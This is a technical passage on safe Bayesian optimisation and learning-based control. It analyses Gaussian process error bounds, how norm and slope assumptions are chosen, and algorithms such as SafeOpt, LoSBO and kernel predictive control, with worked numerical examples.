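If the engineers know that the safety margin stays within ±2 and changes by at most 2 per unit of x, they can justify B = 4 on the interval from 0 to 3. But the noise-free error bound at x = 0.5 is then 2.72, so the kernel adds nothing useful to the known range, and the engineers still cannot use the setting even though B is well founded.

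Fiedler and colleagues suggested in 2021 that domain knowledge could supply B, but left a systematic method for future work. The superconvergence paper, published in May 2026, still finds that reasonable prior knowledge does not in general give an upper limit on B. One can avoid B by directly assuming a limit on the slope of f, as a later section discusses.

A common substitute is to estimate the norm and add a safety margin. In a worked example, Fiedler and colleagues take a simulated function of norm 2 and set B = 3. The margin works there because they know the true norm. On a real machine, a factor of 1.5 is enough only if the estimate is at least two thirds of the true norm, which needs a separate argument. The margin also loosens the error bound. In the running example, raising B from 2 to 3 raises the bound at x = 0.5 from 1.02 to 1.37, which rules out that setting.

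### Estimating B from noisy readings

The norm of the interpolant rises towards the norm of f as exact readings accumulate. Hashimoto and colleagues proposed using this rise to estimate B. A later heuristic extrapolates the rise to its limit, assuming that it follows an exponential curve. The estimate can be too low if the readings have missed part of the function. For the downward bump, adding a third reading at x = 3 raises the norm of the interpolant from 0.04 to 2.

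Two more recent methods compare f with random functions that fit the same readings. *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) builds each random function from bumps at the measured inputs and many more at random places. It draws the coefficients of the extra bumps between −a and a, where the user chooses a, and then adjusts the other coefficients until the function fits the readings. A small neural network proposes a value for B, and the algorithm accepts it if it is at least the average norm of the random functions plus an allowance for the finite number drawn.

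For a function of norm 1, this threshold was 5.71 after 5 readings, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. The guarantee assumes that the norm of f is at most the expected norm of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail, especially when f has a very large norm, readings are few and the cap is too small. If the proposed value fails the check even with the maximum number of random functions, the algorithm multiplies it by a user-chosen safety factor, and the theorem no longer applies to the result.

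Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) replace the average with a high quantile in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*. They draw 1,000 random functions, discard the nearly 80 with the largest norms and take the largest norm that remains. If a recurrent neural network predicts a larger value, they use that instead. With 99% confidence over the random draws, the resulting B is large enough with probability at least 90%, and this guarantee does not depend on the network.

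This guarantee requires that the norm of f and the norms of the random functions are drawn independently from the same distribution. Tokmak and colleagues concede that f is a single fixed function in the frequentist setting, so the assumption puts a prior on f and the method is essentially Bayesian.

Noise aside, the measured values affect both checks only through ‖s‖, the norm of the interpolant, which was already available as a lower limit. The squared norm of each random function is ‖s‖² plus the squared norm of a remainder that is zero at every measured input. The distribution of the remainder depends on the kernel, the measured inputs, the cap and the number of extra bumps, but not on the measured values. The user's settings therefore determine what is added to ‖s‖². More readings tighten the result, whatever their values, because they leave less room for the remainder.

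In a test of the 2025 method on 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10, the estimate was too small in two cases. The test was fairly easy at the start of each run because, with 500 bumps and a cap of 1, the random functions have a typical norm of about 13 before any reading, which is larger than the norm of any test function. The result shows that the method works when its generator produces functions with large enough norms. It remains unclear how a user would know whether the norms are large enough for a real machine.

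The failure probabilities also add up. If the error bound may fail with probability 1% and the estimate of B with probability 10%, the combined guarantee drops to 89%. Discarding only the largest of the 1,000 norms would lower the 10% to about 0.7%, but it would also make B larger and would not make the assumption about f more plausible.

### Estimating B when f can be computed exactly

Sometimes f is a slow computer program instead of an unknown machine. A model predictive controller, for instance, solves an optimisation problem at every time step, which may take too long on the device. Engineers then want a fast approximation with a guaranteed error bound. They can safely run the slow program offline at any input and get noise-free outputs.

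For this case, *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* gives an estimate with a firmer theoretical basis. It again splits ‖f‖² into ‖s‖², which can be computed, and ‖f − s‖², which is unknown. For finitely smooth kernels such as the Matérn family, the unknown term shrinks as a power of the fill distance h if f is somewhat smoother than membership in the RKHS requires. This faster convergence is called "superconvergence". The user does not need to know how smooth f is.

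The procedure computes ‖s‖² on finer and finer grids and fits the curve c − c′h^b to the results. The curve tends to c as h goes to zero, so √c estimates the norm of f. A second version, meant to give an upper bound, fits the rate at which the interpolant changes from one grid to the next and sums the remaining changes as a geometric series.

The tests included functions whose norms are known exactly. For sin(2πx) on the interval from −1 to 1, the results for three Matérn kernels were:

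| Kernel | true norm | estimate | estimated upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matérn 0 (Laplace) | 4.49880 | 4.49859 | 4.49873 |
| Matérn 1 | 21.19207 | 21.18989 | 21.28833 |
| Matérn 2 | 64.68946 | 64.73353 | 65.03068 |

The paper states that the second version always gave an upper bound, but in the first row the output falls below the value it should bound. The shortfall is too small to matter in practice, though it confirms that the output is an estimate and needs a safety margin.

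The same function has a norm of 4.5 or 65 depending on the kernel, so a value of B is meaningful only with a stated kernel. The function |x| is a more extreme case, with a norm of 1.53 under the Laplace kernel and no finite norm under the two smoother kernels.

In a control example, the method estimated a norm of 45.96 for the predictive controller of a chemical reactor. The error of an interpolant through 50 random points stayed within the resulting bound at every point of a 100 × 100 grid.

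The theory is exact only in the limit of ever finer grids. Any finite grid can miss a narrow spike between its points, and the estimate would then miss it too. The method also needs many evaluations, up to 513 points in one dimension and 6,561 in two. It does not yet cover noisy readings or the squared-exponential kernel. It would not help the heating engineers, who get one noisy reading a day and cannot safely try every setting.

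### An uncertain length scale

Practitioners usually fit the length scale by maximum likelihood, which selects the value that makes the readings most probable. In the example, with λ and the height of the kernel held fixed, this gives ℓ = 5.3. The readings are only 2.5 times as probable under ℓ = 5.3 as under ℓ = 1, so they hardly distinguish the two. Yet the error bound at x = 0.5 falls from 1.02 to 0.44, and the upper limit on f(0.5) to 1.49. But a function that meets the original assumptions can pass exactly through both readings and reach 1.71.

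Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2021), in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, warn that with few data, short and long length scales both fit the readings, and the most likely value may be too long. This applies to each input's length scale, including the one along the context. Berkenkamp and colleagues gradually shorten the length scale and raise B, so that the assumed space eventually contains f. Tokmak and colleagues point out that this method does not guarantee when that happens, and a safety claim would need such a guarantee.

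Fiedler and colleagues allow for a wrong kernel directly. They assume that the true kernel differs from the one in use by at most e for every pair of inputs, and that B limits the norm of f in the true kernel's space. Their robust bound widens σ(x) and adds C(x)‖y‖ for the possible shift in the prediction, where

C(x) = ( 1/λ + ‖(K + λI)⁻¹‖ )( ‖k(x)‖ + √n·e ) + ‖(K + λI)⁻¹‖·√n·e.

C(x) stays large even when e is zero and the two kernels agree. In the running example, C(x)‖y‖ alone is then 168 at x = 0.5, although the function stays between −2 and 2. Fiedler and colleagues report "some conservatism" in their simulations, where the robust bound contained every test function but had an average width of about 95 for functions of norm 2.

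Much of the excess comes from one step of the proof, which bounds the difference between two inverse matrices by the sum of their norms. Bounding that difference by n·e·‖(K + λI)⁻¹‖/λ instead makes the extra term vanish as e goes to zero. Even with this change, an error of e = 0.001 adds 0.52 at x = 0.5 in the example, and halving the length scale changes the kernel by as much as 0.47. So when λ is small, the result is useful only for tiny errors in the kernel, and a length scale that is wrong by a factor of two causes an error far too large for it.

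Capone and colleagues use the readings to find a range of plausible length scales. They start from a prior over length scales, compute the posterior, and choose a lower vector ℓ′ and an upper vector ℓ″ that enclose most of its probability. Their error bound uses the posterior standard deviation for the shortest length scales, multiplied by

G·( β + 2‖y‖/√λ ), with G² = the product of ℓ″ᵢ/ℓ′ᵢ over all inputs.

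Here β is the largest scaling factor needed for any length scale in the range. The term with ‖y‖ allows for the difference between predictions made with different length scales.

For a range from 0.5 to 2 in the running example, the multiplier is at least 60 and the error bound at x = 0.5 exceeds 51. With 21 inputs, each uncertain by a factor of two, G alone is about 1,450. Capone and colleagues acknowledge that the multiplier takes very high values, and in their experiments they replace it with √2. The experiments therefore test the shorter length scales without testing the guarantee. The table shows how often test readings fell outside the interval:

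| Data set and number of training points | shortest plausible length scales | maximum likelihood | average over length scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices, 50 | 19% | 41% | 36% |
| Boston house prices, 450 | 35% | 48% | 44% |
| Sarcos robot arm, 850 | 8% | 98% | 76% |
| Sarcos robot arm, 10,000 | 1% | 97% | not computed |

A well-calibrated normal interval of this width would miss about 16% of readings. The maximum likelihood intervals missed far more on the robot arm, even with 10,000 points, so more data did not fix the overconfidence. The shorter length scales helped on every dataset, but their intervals still missed more than a third of the test readings on the house prices with the larger training set.

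The approach assumes that the length scales come from the prior and that f is then drawn from the corresponding Gaussian process, so it no longer provides a guarantee for one fixed function. Capone and colleagues see no direct frequentist counterpart and take this as an argument for the Bayesian view. A frequentist can still assume a shortest plausible length scale and raise B by the factor given earlier, but must justify that length scale without a posterior.

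### A prior over functions in place of B

The Bayesian route can remove B altogether. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*, assume that f is a draw from the Gaussian process and that the noise is normal with variance λ. They apply the tail bound for normal variables to the posterior at M grid points and, like Teutsch and colleagues, use continuity in between. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all x,

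|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ √(2 ln(M/δ))·σ(x) + an allowance for the gaps.

The allowance needs a limit on the slope of f, which engineers may know from physics. If they don't, they can use a limit that Lederer and colleagues derive from the prior, which holds with high probability. The error bound conditions on the readings, so the controller may use earlier readings to choose where to measure next, which is useful for tuning.

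Dropping B does not make the bound narrow. In the example, it is about 2.0 at x = 0.5 with a well-chosen grid and the slope limit from the prior, slightly narrower than Abbasi-Yadkori's 2.17 for adaptive inputs. This bound rules out the setting that Proposition 2 permits with B = 2.

Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2021), in *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, object to norm assumptions because the constants are hard to determine and because a smoother kernel has a smaller RKHS, so the guarantee covers fewer functions. A Gaussian process does spread its probability over a space larger than the RKHS, but the 2019 paper overstates the gain when it equates the draws for a squared-exponential kernel with all continuous functions. Draws can come arbitrarily close to any continuous function, but every draw is infinitely differentiable. A safety margin with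 a kink therefore has probability zero under this prior, and it has no finite norm in the RKHS either.

The user must still choose the length scale, and a prior that favours overly smooth functions makes σ(x) too small. The 2021 paper therefore uses known limits on the derivatives of f as constraints when fitting the length scale. Unlike B, these limits are something engineers know. As with credible intervals, the resulting guarantee holds only on average over functions drawn from the prior.

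### Testing the bound in simulation

Before relying on a bound, one can test it on functions that satisfy its assumptions. To do this, one draws functions of norm B from the assumed RKHS, simulates noisy readings of each, computes the bound, and checks on a fine grid whether the function stays within it. One must count failures separately for each function, because an average over all the functions could hide one for which the bound nearly always fails.

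Fiedler and colleagues ran this test in 2021 for their adaptive bound. They drew 50 functions of norm 2 on the interval from −1 to 1 and simulated 10,000 data sets for each, with 50 random inputs per data set and normal noise with standard deviation 0.5. When the kernel was correct, the bound never failed for either the squared-exponential or the Matérn kernel, at values of δ from 0.1 to 0.0001. The scaling factor for the squared-exponential kernel averaged 4.45 at δ = 0.01.

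They then tried smaller factors. A factor of 2 produced no failures with the Matérn kernel, but factors close to 2 failed far more than 1% of the time with the squared-exponential kernel. A hand-picked factor's success on one problem is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another.

The test also exposed a wrong length scale. When the functions had length scale 0.5 and the regression used 0.2, no failures occurred. With the two values swapped, some functions broke the bound more often than allowed:

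| Permitted failure rate δ | functions that exceeded it, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 6 |
| 0.001 | 12 |
| 0.0001 | 13 |

The longer length scale also lowered the scaling factor at δ = 0.01 from 4.45 to 4.16, which narrowed the bound when it should have been wider.

These failures appeared only when Fiedler and colleagues drew functions as random combinations of up to 50 orthonormal basis functions, which are mutually orthogonal and have norm 1. When they used the more common method of adding up bumps at random places, they found no function that exceeded its permitted rate, so a tester who had used only bumps would have approved the wrong length scale. The basis functions produced sharper turns at the same norm.

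The test can also pass a faulty formula. The simulations used λ = 0.5 and the 2021 formula, which lacks the factor 1/√λ and is false for small λ. Restoring the factor would raise 4.45 to at least 5.5, yet the bound never failed with the smaller value. A test should therefore use the same λ, measured inputs and noise as the real application. It also needs enough repetitions, because if no failures occur in N data sets, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/N at 95% confidence. For 10,000 data sets that is 0.0003, which is too high to confirm δ = 0.0001.

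Repeating the test cannot show that the real f belongs to the assumed space, because the tester draws every function from that space. Random functions are also far from the worst case within it. If a function of norm B has random coefficients on m orthonormal basis functions, its typical noise-free error is at most 1/√m of the worst case. Suppose that, in the running example, the tester draws functions of norm 4 with m = 50, while the bound assumes B = 2. Their typical noise-free error at x = 0.5 is at most 0.19, far below the bound of 1.02, so the tester would see practically no failures there. For the worst function of norm 4, the error exceeds the same bound practically every time. The tester can add this function to the list for each setting that the controller is likely to use, because the derivation of the noise-free bound gives it explicitly as a scaled copy of r.

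## Using the bound to restrict a controller

The conservative rule works with any error bound η(x) and any threshold τ for the safety margin. A controller may use x only if

μ(x) − η(x) ≥ τ,

and must otherwise take the fallback. With a uniform bound, the probability that it ever picks an unsafe setting this way is at most δ.

In the running example, where τ is 0, the controller may use x = 0.5 under the 2021 bound by Fiedler and colleagues, which gives a lower limit of 0.16, but must take the fallback under Abbasi-Yadkori's bound, which gives a lower limit of −0.98. Among settings from 0 to 3, the controller may use any up to 1.13 under the 2021 bound, but only those from 0 to 0.16 and from 0.89 to 1.07 under Abbasi-Yadkori's.

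Since the 2021 bound requires inputs fixed in advance, most controllers that learn on the job need Abbasi-Yadkori's bound or a deterministic one.

### SafeOpt: tuning inside a certified set

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, searches for the best setting of a machine while trying only settings that it has certified as safe. Engineers have used it and its variants to tune quadrotor controllers and deep brain stimulation. It needs a finite list of candidate settings, at least one setting known to be safe, and a limit L on the slope of f (a Lipschitz constant). As Fiedler and colleagues describe it, each round has four steps:

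1. Compute the interval μ(x) ± βσ(x) for every candidate and keep only its overlap with the intervals from earlier rounds.
2. Enlarge the permitted set. A candidate x′ joins if some permitted setting x has a lower limit ℓ(x) with ℓ(x) − L|x − x′| ≥ τ.
3. Within the permitted set, mark the settings that could still be the best and those whose measurement might enlarge the set further.
4. Measure the marked setting with the widest interval, and start again.

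Suppose that in the example the candidates run from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.05 and the engineers know that L = 1.5. Abbasi-Yadkori's bound gives a lower limit of 0.57 at x = 0, which certifies every setting within 0.57 / 1.5 = 0.38 of that point. The lower limit of 0.27 at x = 1 certifies the settings within 0.18 of that point. Neither range includes x = 0.5, so that setting is not yet permitted. The widest interval in the permitted set is at x = 0.35, so SafeOpt measures there. If the reading is 1.2, the lower limit at x = 0.5 rises from −0.98 to 0.40, and SafeOpt may use that setting in the next round.

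If β and L are valid, SafeOpt avoids all unsafe settings with probability at least 1 − δ and approaches the best setting it can reach safely from its starting point. If a better setting lies beyond an unsafe region, SafeOpt will never find it. SafeOpt is also impractical in more than about three dimensions, because the grid of candidate settings becomes too large to search.

### What happens when someone picks β by hand

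The guarantee depends on β, but as far as Fiedler and colleagues knew, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants replaced the theoretical value of β with a heuristic, typically a constant of 2, 3 or 4. They tested how this substitution affects safety.

They first tested the error bound alone. They drew 100 functions of norm 10 from the RKHS of a squared-exponential kernel, simulated 10,000 data sets of 100 readings for each, and checked whether the function stayed within μ(x) ± 2σ(x). On average, the bound failed in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets per function. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, close to the largest value possible with that average (about 4,450). The bound must therefore have failed in nearly all data sets for some functions and in hardly any for others.

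Choosing β = 2 amounts to assuming that f lies between −2 and 2 far from the data, but a function of norm 10 can reach 10. The measured inputs in this test lay between 0 and 1, while the check covered inputs from −2 to 2, so many of the failures probably occurred where there were no data.

A bound can fail at inputs that the controller never uses, so Fiedler and colleagues also ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 functions. They set the safety threshold a little below each function's average value and gave the algorithm a slope limit 10% above the true one. They compared SafeOpt using β = 2 with Real-β-SafeOpt, which computes Abbasi-Yadkori's factor from the data with δ = 0.01 and therefore needs a bound B on the function's norm. The true norm was 10.

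| Version | runs with an unsafe trial, average | same, worst function | runs "not started" | final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| computed β, B = 2.5 | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| computed β, B = 10 | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| computed β, B = 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |

Final performance measures how far the chosen setting lies above the threshold, as a share of the best possible. Fiedler and colleagues do not define "not started", but it presumably means that the algorithm never certified a setting beyond its starting point.

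On the worst function, 2,862 of the 10,000 runs broke the safety limit when β was fixed at 2. No run on any function broke it with a computed β and the true norm.

With the norm bound B set to a quarter of the true norm, 1,338 runs on the worst function broke the limit, although the formula for β was valid and at most 100 should have done so at δ = 1%. The violation rate averaged over all functions was 0.859%, which looks compatible with δ, so a tester who pooled the runs would have approved the wrong B.

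A wrong length scale also caused violations. Fiedler and colleagues report that when Real-β-SafeOpt was run with a length scale four times too long, unsafe trials occurred in 12.57% of all runs, but in only 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because the worst function's violation rate can't be lower than the average, but both are far above 1%.

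Without the doubled ln det term in the paper's formula for β, Real-β-SafeOpt would start more often and should still be safe.

### LoSBO: safety from a slope limit

SafeOpt already uses a slope limit, and Fiedler and colleagues noticed that it can carry the whole burden of safety if the noise also has a hard limit E. Their algorithm, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization or LoSBO, changes only the step that enlarges the permitted set. After a reading yᵢ at xᵢ, it permits every x with

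yᵢ − E − L|x − xᵢ| ≥ τ.

The guarantee holds because the true value at xᵢ is at least yᵢ − E, and f can fall by at most L|x − xᵢ| between xᵢ and x. It is deterministic and does not depend on a kernel, a norm bound or β. The Gaussian process now only determines which permitted setting to measure next, so a poor choice of β can slow the search without making it unsafe.

If the noise in the example never exceeds 0.1 and L = 1.5, LoSBO permits every setting from 0 to 1.53 straight away. At x = 0.5, the reading at 0 guarantees a margin of 1.2 − 0.1 − 0.75 = 0.35. That setting remains permitted as long as L is at most 2.2.

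The norm bound B = 2 implies only that the slope is at most 2.83, and with that limit LoSBO cannot permit x = 0.5. An engineer who knows B is therefore better off using a kernel bound than the slope limit that B implies. LoSBO is useful when separate knowledge gives a smaller slope limit L.

In practice, E may need to be larger than the true noise limit. If f(x) is just above the threshold, a safe trial can still produce a reading below it, and the operator may trigger an unnecessary emergency stop. Fiedler and colleagues suggest doubling E to avoid these false alarms, and did so in their experiments. In the example, doubling E lowers the largest admissible L from 2.2 to 2.

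In the comparison with SafeOpt, LoSBO had no unsafe trials, failed to start in only 0.018% of runs, and reached a final performance of 90.90%, better than any version of SafeOpt in the table. Fiedler and colleagues attribute this to the optimistic β = 2, which LoSBO can use without risk. There is no proof that LoSBO will find the best reachable setting. They suspect that it explores badly on some functions, but they did not encounter any.

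LoSBO still needs a grid. A variant called LoS-GP-UCB avoids it because the permitted set is a union of balls around the measured inputs, and an ordinary local optimiser can search each ball separately. The variant did slightly worse than LoSBO in one dimension. Fiedler and colleagues also ran it on test functions in up to ten dimensions.

#### Is L easier to know than B?

In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) argue that engineers cannot currently derive a reliable norm bound from ordinary engineering knowledge. They consider a slope limit easier to justify because it has a plain meaning, which is how much the margin can change per unit of the setting, and can come from physics or a high-fidelity simulation. They add that practitioners have to judge the assumption case by case.

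The argument from physics is the stronger of the two, but a simulator accurate enough to supply L could also supply an estimate of B, by the methods for functions that a program can compute exactly. Physics also may not give L directly for a tuning problem. An engineer may know how fast a room can heat up, but f maps controller gains to a performance score, and the slope of f depends on the whole closed loop. For some scores, the slope grows without bound as the gains approach instability.

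That last difficulty is less serious on a continuous range of settings. There, f must cross the threshold τ before it becomes unsafe, so the proof needs the slope limit only where f is still above τ.

Estimating L from measurements on the machine does not solve the problem, because each measurement must be safe before L is known. The published experiments took L from the true function and added 10%, so they show how LoSBO performs with a correct slope limit but don't measure the damage from a wrong one. A slope limit that is too small breaks the guarantee, just as a norm bound that is too small does, but a process engineer can look at a slope limit and object if it seems wrong.

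### Predictive control with tightened constraints

SafeOpt and LoSBO choose settings for a whole trial. Many controllers must instead choose an input at every time step, and an input that is harmless now can make a violation unavoidable a few steps later. Model predictive control deals with this by planning the next N inputs, applying the first and then planning again. *KPC* (Kernel Predictive Control; Maddalena, Scharnhorst and colleagues, 2020) builds the error bound into the plan.

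KPC learns a separate model for each horizon t, which predicts the state after t steps directly from the current state and the t planned inputs. Applying a one-step model repeatedly would require passing the uncertainty from each step through a nonlinear function, and every approximation along the way would widen it. The deterministic bound for noise with a hard limit then gives a box around each predicted state, and the true state must lie in that box.

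The planner requires every box to fit inside the allowed region. A linear limit a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ ≤ c on a two-part state becomes

a₁μ₁ + a₂μ₂ + |a₁|η₁ + |a₂|η₂ ≤ c,

so the limit moves inwards by exactly the worst error in that direction. If a room must stay below 26 °C and the model predicts 25.2 °C, the planner accepts an error bound of 0.5 and rejects one of 1. The last box must also fit inside a smaller region where a simple local controller is known to keep the system safe.

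If the planner finds such a plan, Maddalena and colleagues prove that the true system will follow it into the safe region without breaking a constraint. They note that success now does not guarantee that the planner will succeed at the next step. If it fails, the proof still covers the rest of the last certified plan, so the controller can carry that out and then hand over to the local controller.

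Replanning succeeds more often if only the overlap of several boxes has to satisfy the constraint. A state two steps ahead lies in the box that the planner computes now, and also in the boxes that follow from earlier starting states and the inputs applied since, so it must lie in their overlap.

Using a separate model for each step has drawbacks. The model for step N takes the current state and N inputs, so its input space grows with the horizon, and the training data must contain experiments N steps long. Each model also needs its own norm bound, because applying a one-step function with a small norm ten times can produce a much rougher function. The guarantee covers noise in the training data but assumes that the current state is known exactly and that no disturbance acts on the system, so a gust of wind during the plan could invalidate it.

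### A safety filter for each input

A safety filter leaves the planning to another controller, possibly a learned policy, and corrects its inputs only where necessary. One way to build it uses a control barrier function b, a function of the system's state x that is non-negative exactly where the state is safe. For a car following another, b could be the distance to the car ahead minus the required gap. (The barrier functions used earlier for certified safety probabilities follow a different convention.)

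The filter requires the input u to satisfy

(rate of change of b under u) + αb(x) ≥ 0, with α > 0.

The value of b may fall quickly well inside the safe region but must not fall at the boundary, where b = 0, so the state cannot leave the region.

The rate of change depends on a model of the system, and the model may be wrong. Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty*, learn the difference between the true rate and the rate that the model predicts. This difference is the target function f(x, u). It is a single number however many variables describe the state, which makes it easier to learn than the full dynamics. The constraint then becomes

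(modelled rate) + μ(x, u) − βσ(x, u) + αb(x) ≥ 0.

Castañeda and colleagues consider the large class of systems in which the input u acts linearly on the rate, and choose a kernel with the same structure. The prediction is then linear in u and the posterior variance is quadratic, so finding the smallest permitted input is a convex problem that standard solvers handle quickly. A filter would instead find the permitted input closest to the policy's proposed input.

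There may be no permitted input at all. Castañeda and colleagues prove necessary and sufficient conditions for one to exist at a given state. The case of a single input shows what is at stake. Write the left side of the constraint as

a + cu − β√(p² + q²u²).

Here a is the estimated value without any input, c is the estimated effect of one unit of input, and p and q are their posterior standard deviations, assumed uncorrelated. There are two cases:

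- If |c| > βq, a large enough input always satisfies the constraint. The data then settle which direction of input makes the system safer.
- If |c| < βq, a permitted input exists only if a ≥ p√(β² − c²/q²). The system must already be safe enough with little or no input.

For β = 3, p = 0.2, c = 1 and q = 0.25, the effect of the input is certain enough that the filter finds a solution even when a = −0.5. This solution requires u ≥ 2.4, whereas with a perfect model u ≥ 0.5 would be enough. If q is 0.5 instead, the filter finds a solution only when a is at least 0.45. A real actuator also has limits, so it may not be able to supply the required input.

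The size of β is therefore decisive. Castañeda and colleagues state their guarantee using the old factor from Srinivas and colleagues, which was about 507 in the running example. With a factor that large, q would have to be less than 1/500 of the effect, so Abbasi-Yadkori's factor is a better choice.

Besides the assumption about β, the guarantee requires that the barrier function, which was designed for the model, also be valid for the true system, and that the filter have exact measurements of the state. The training data come from differences between successive values of b, which approximate its rate of change with a small systematic error. A zero-mean noise assumption does not cover that error, but adding a bias term to the bound would. The conditions also apply to one state at a time, so having a permitted input now does not ensure that there will be one later. The filter therefore needs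 a separate fallback for states where no input is permitted.

### Three bounds in one control problem

Teutsch and colleagues compared three bounds on a control problem that they took over from Lahr and colleagues. The state x and the input u determine the next state:

next state = 0.5x + u − 1 + f(x), with f(x) = exp(−x²) sin(10x).

Only f is unknown to the controller. It must keep the next state at or above 0.05x, using an input between −2.05 and 2.05, and aims to minimise the sum of the squares of the next state and the input. It replaces f(x) by μ(x) − η(x) in the safety constraint. Teutsch and colleagues counted the test states between −2 and 2 at which the controller had a permitted input, as they had in their chi-squared test on the same system. The noise was now sub-Gaussian, with δ = 0.001 and B = 1.

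| Bound | share of states with a permitted input | cost after 1,000 readings |
|---|---|---|
| Abbasi-Yadkori | lowest throughout | higher |
| Fiedler and colleagues (2021) | highest with few readings, by less than 1.1% | higher |
| grid bound of Teutsch and colleagues | highest with many readings | lowest, close to that of a perfect model |

A little algebra shows what drives these results. The constraint requires u ≥ 1 − 0.45x − μ(x) + η(x), so a permitted input exists exactly when

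η(x) ≤ 1.05 + 0.45x + μ(x).

With perfect knowledge of f, every test state has an allowed input. Near x = −0.16, however, the slack is only about 0.004, so any realistic error bound rules out every input there. The share of states with an allowed input can therefore approach 100% but is unlikely to reach it.

Caution can raise the control cost even where the controller can act. At x = 0, where f is zero, a controller with a perfect model uses u = 1 and has a cost of 1. A controller that also predicts zero but has an error bound of 0.5 must use u = 1.5, which raises the cost to 2.5.

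The benchmark sets B = 1, which is too small, and this flaw affects all three bounds. B = 1 covers the largest value of f but not its norm, which is about 2.4 under the chosen kernel with its length scale of only 0.07. A rough check confirms that the norm exceeds 1. At x = ±0.16 and ±0.47, f is about 0.98 and 0.80 in magnitude, and the kernel is close to zero between any two of these four points. The squared norm is therefore at least about 3.2, the sum of the four squared values.

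The error makes the controller look better than it is, especially when data are scarce. Before any readings are taken, B = 1 alone limits f to ±1, and the controller has a permitted input at 53% of the states. With B = 2.4, it would have no permitted input at any state. The ranking should stay the same because a larger B widens all three bounds by nearly the same amount, but the nominal 99.9% confidence does not apply.

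The comparison also overstates the disadvantage of Abbasi-Yadkori's bound, because Teutsch and colleagues again left it uncapped and used the formula with the doubled ln det term. Abbasi-Yadkori's bound is the only one of the three that would remain valid for readings collected while the controller is operating.

### The cost of caution

A valid bound can prevent a controller from starting. In the SafeOpt experiments, doubling the assumed norm B from its true value of 10 to 20 raised the share of runs that never started from 30% to 68%. An engineer who doesn't know the norm and picks a large value to be safe may therefore get an algorithm that never starts.

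Sometimes repeating a measurement lets the search reach new settings. Suppose the first reading in the running example had been 0.5 at x = 0. Abbasi-Yadkori's bound then limits the error there to 0.57, which is too large to certify any new setting. After four readings at x = 0 that average 0.5, the limit is 0.29, and with L = 1.5 SafeOpt can move by about 0.14. In the heating example, where one trial takes a day, that small step would take four days.

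Shrinking β instead is tempting because it improves performance immediately, while the resulting violations are easy to miss. In the experiments of Fiedler and colleagues, replacing the valid factor with 2 raised final performance from 82% to 89% and nearly eliminated the runs that did not start. The violations were rare on average and occurred mostly on a few functions. An engineer who tried β = 2 once on each of 20 randomly drawn functions of this kind would have a 45% chance of seeing no violation.

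The right β can't be found by trial and error, because a value that is too small becomes apparent only when something unsafe happens. The controller could be less cautious without losing the guarantee if it used the refined form of Abbasi-Yadkori's bound, a larger λ chosen in advance, or a justifiable slope limit.

A small β is reasonable in some applications. If a crash only ends an experiment and wastes an afternoon, faster learning may be worth a few crashes, and some tuning methods are designed for that situation. Fiedler and colleagues conclude that SafeOpt, as people run it in practice, does not ensure hard safety constraints and instead produces "cautious" behaviour. Anyone who cites SafeOpt's theorem to support a safety claim therefore has to state which β the software used and where its B came from.

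## When the operating context changes

An error bound accounts for a change in the weather, the load or the battery charge only if the model has that variable as an input. With the variable included, the formulas stay the same, but the bound widens in unfamiliar contexts, so the conservative rule excludes settings that it permitted in familiar ones.

### Making the context an input

The running example can use the same kind of product kernel as the heating study, now for pairs (x, c) of setting and context:

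k((x, c), (x′, c′)) = exp(−(x − x′)²) · exp(−(c − c′)²/ℓ²).

The length scale ℓ determines how far the context can move before old readings lose relevance. The derivations of the error bounds do not depend on what an input's coordinates represent, so the bounds also hold when each input is a pair of setting and context. Only the meaning of B changes, because it now bounds the norm of f as a function of both setting and context.

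Suppose both readings in the running example come from one context, say an outdoor temperature of 5 °C, and the context then moves by Δ. The kernel matrix K stays as it was, because the two readings share a context. Every similarity between a reading and an input in the new context shrinks by the factor

ρ = exp(−Δ²/ℓ²).

The weights and the prediction shrink by the same factor, and the posterior variance becomes

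1 − ρ²(1 − σ²(x)),

where σ²(x) is the variance in the old context.

The 2021 bound by Fiedler and colleagues applies here if the engineers fixed their inputs in advance, since the weather does not depend on the sensor's noise. At x = 0.5, its lower limit on the safety margin is 0.855ρ − 2√(1 − 0.880ρ²):

| Context has moved by | ρ | prediction | error at most | f(0.5, c) is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
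| 0 | 1 | 1.19 | 1.02 | 0.16 |
| 0.1ℓ | 0.99 | 1.18 | 1.07 | 0.11 |
| 0.2ℓ | 0.96 | 1.14 | 1.18 | −0.04 |
| 0.32ℓ | 0.90 | 1.07 | 1.37 | −0.30 |
| 0.5ℓ | 0.78 | 0.92 | 1.62 | −0.70 |
| ℓ | 0.37 | 0.44 | 2.00 | −1.56 |

The limit reaches zero at ρ = 0.970, when the context has moved by only 0.17 length scales. From then on, the controller is not allowed to use x = 0.5. Most of the drop in the limit comes from the wider bound. At ρ = 0.9, the bound has grown by 0.35, while the prediction has fallen by 0.12.

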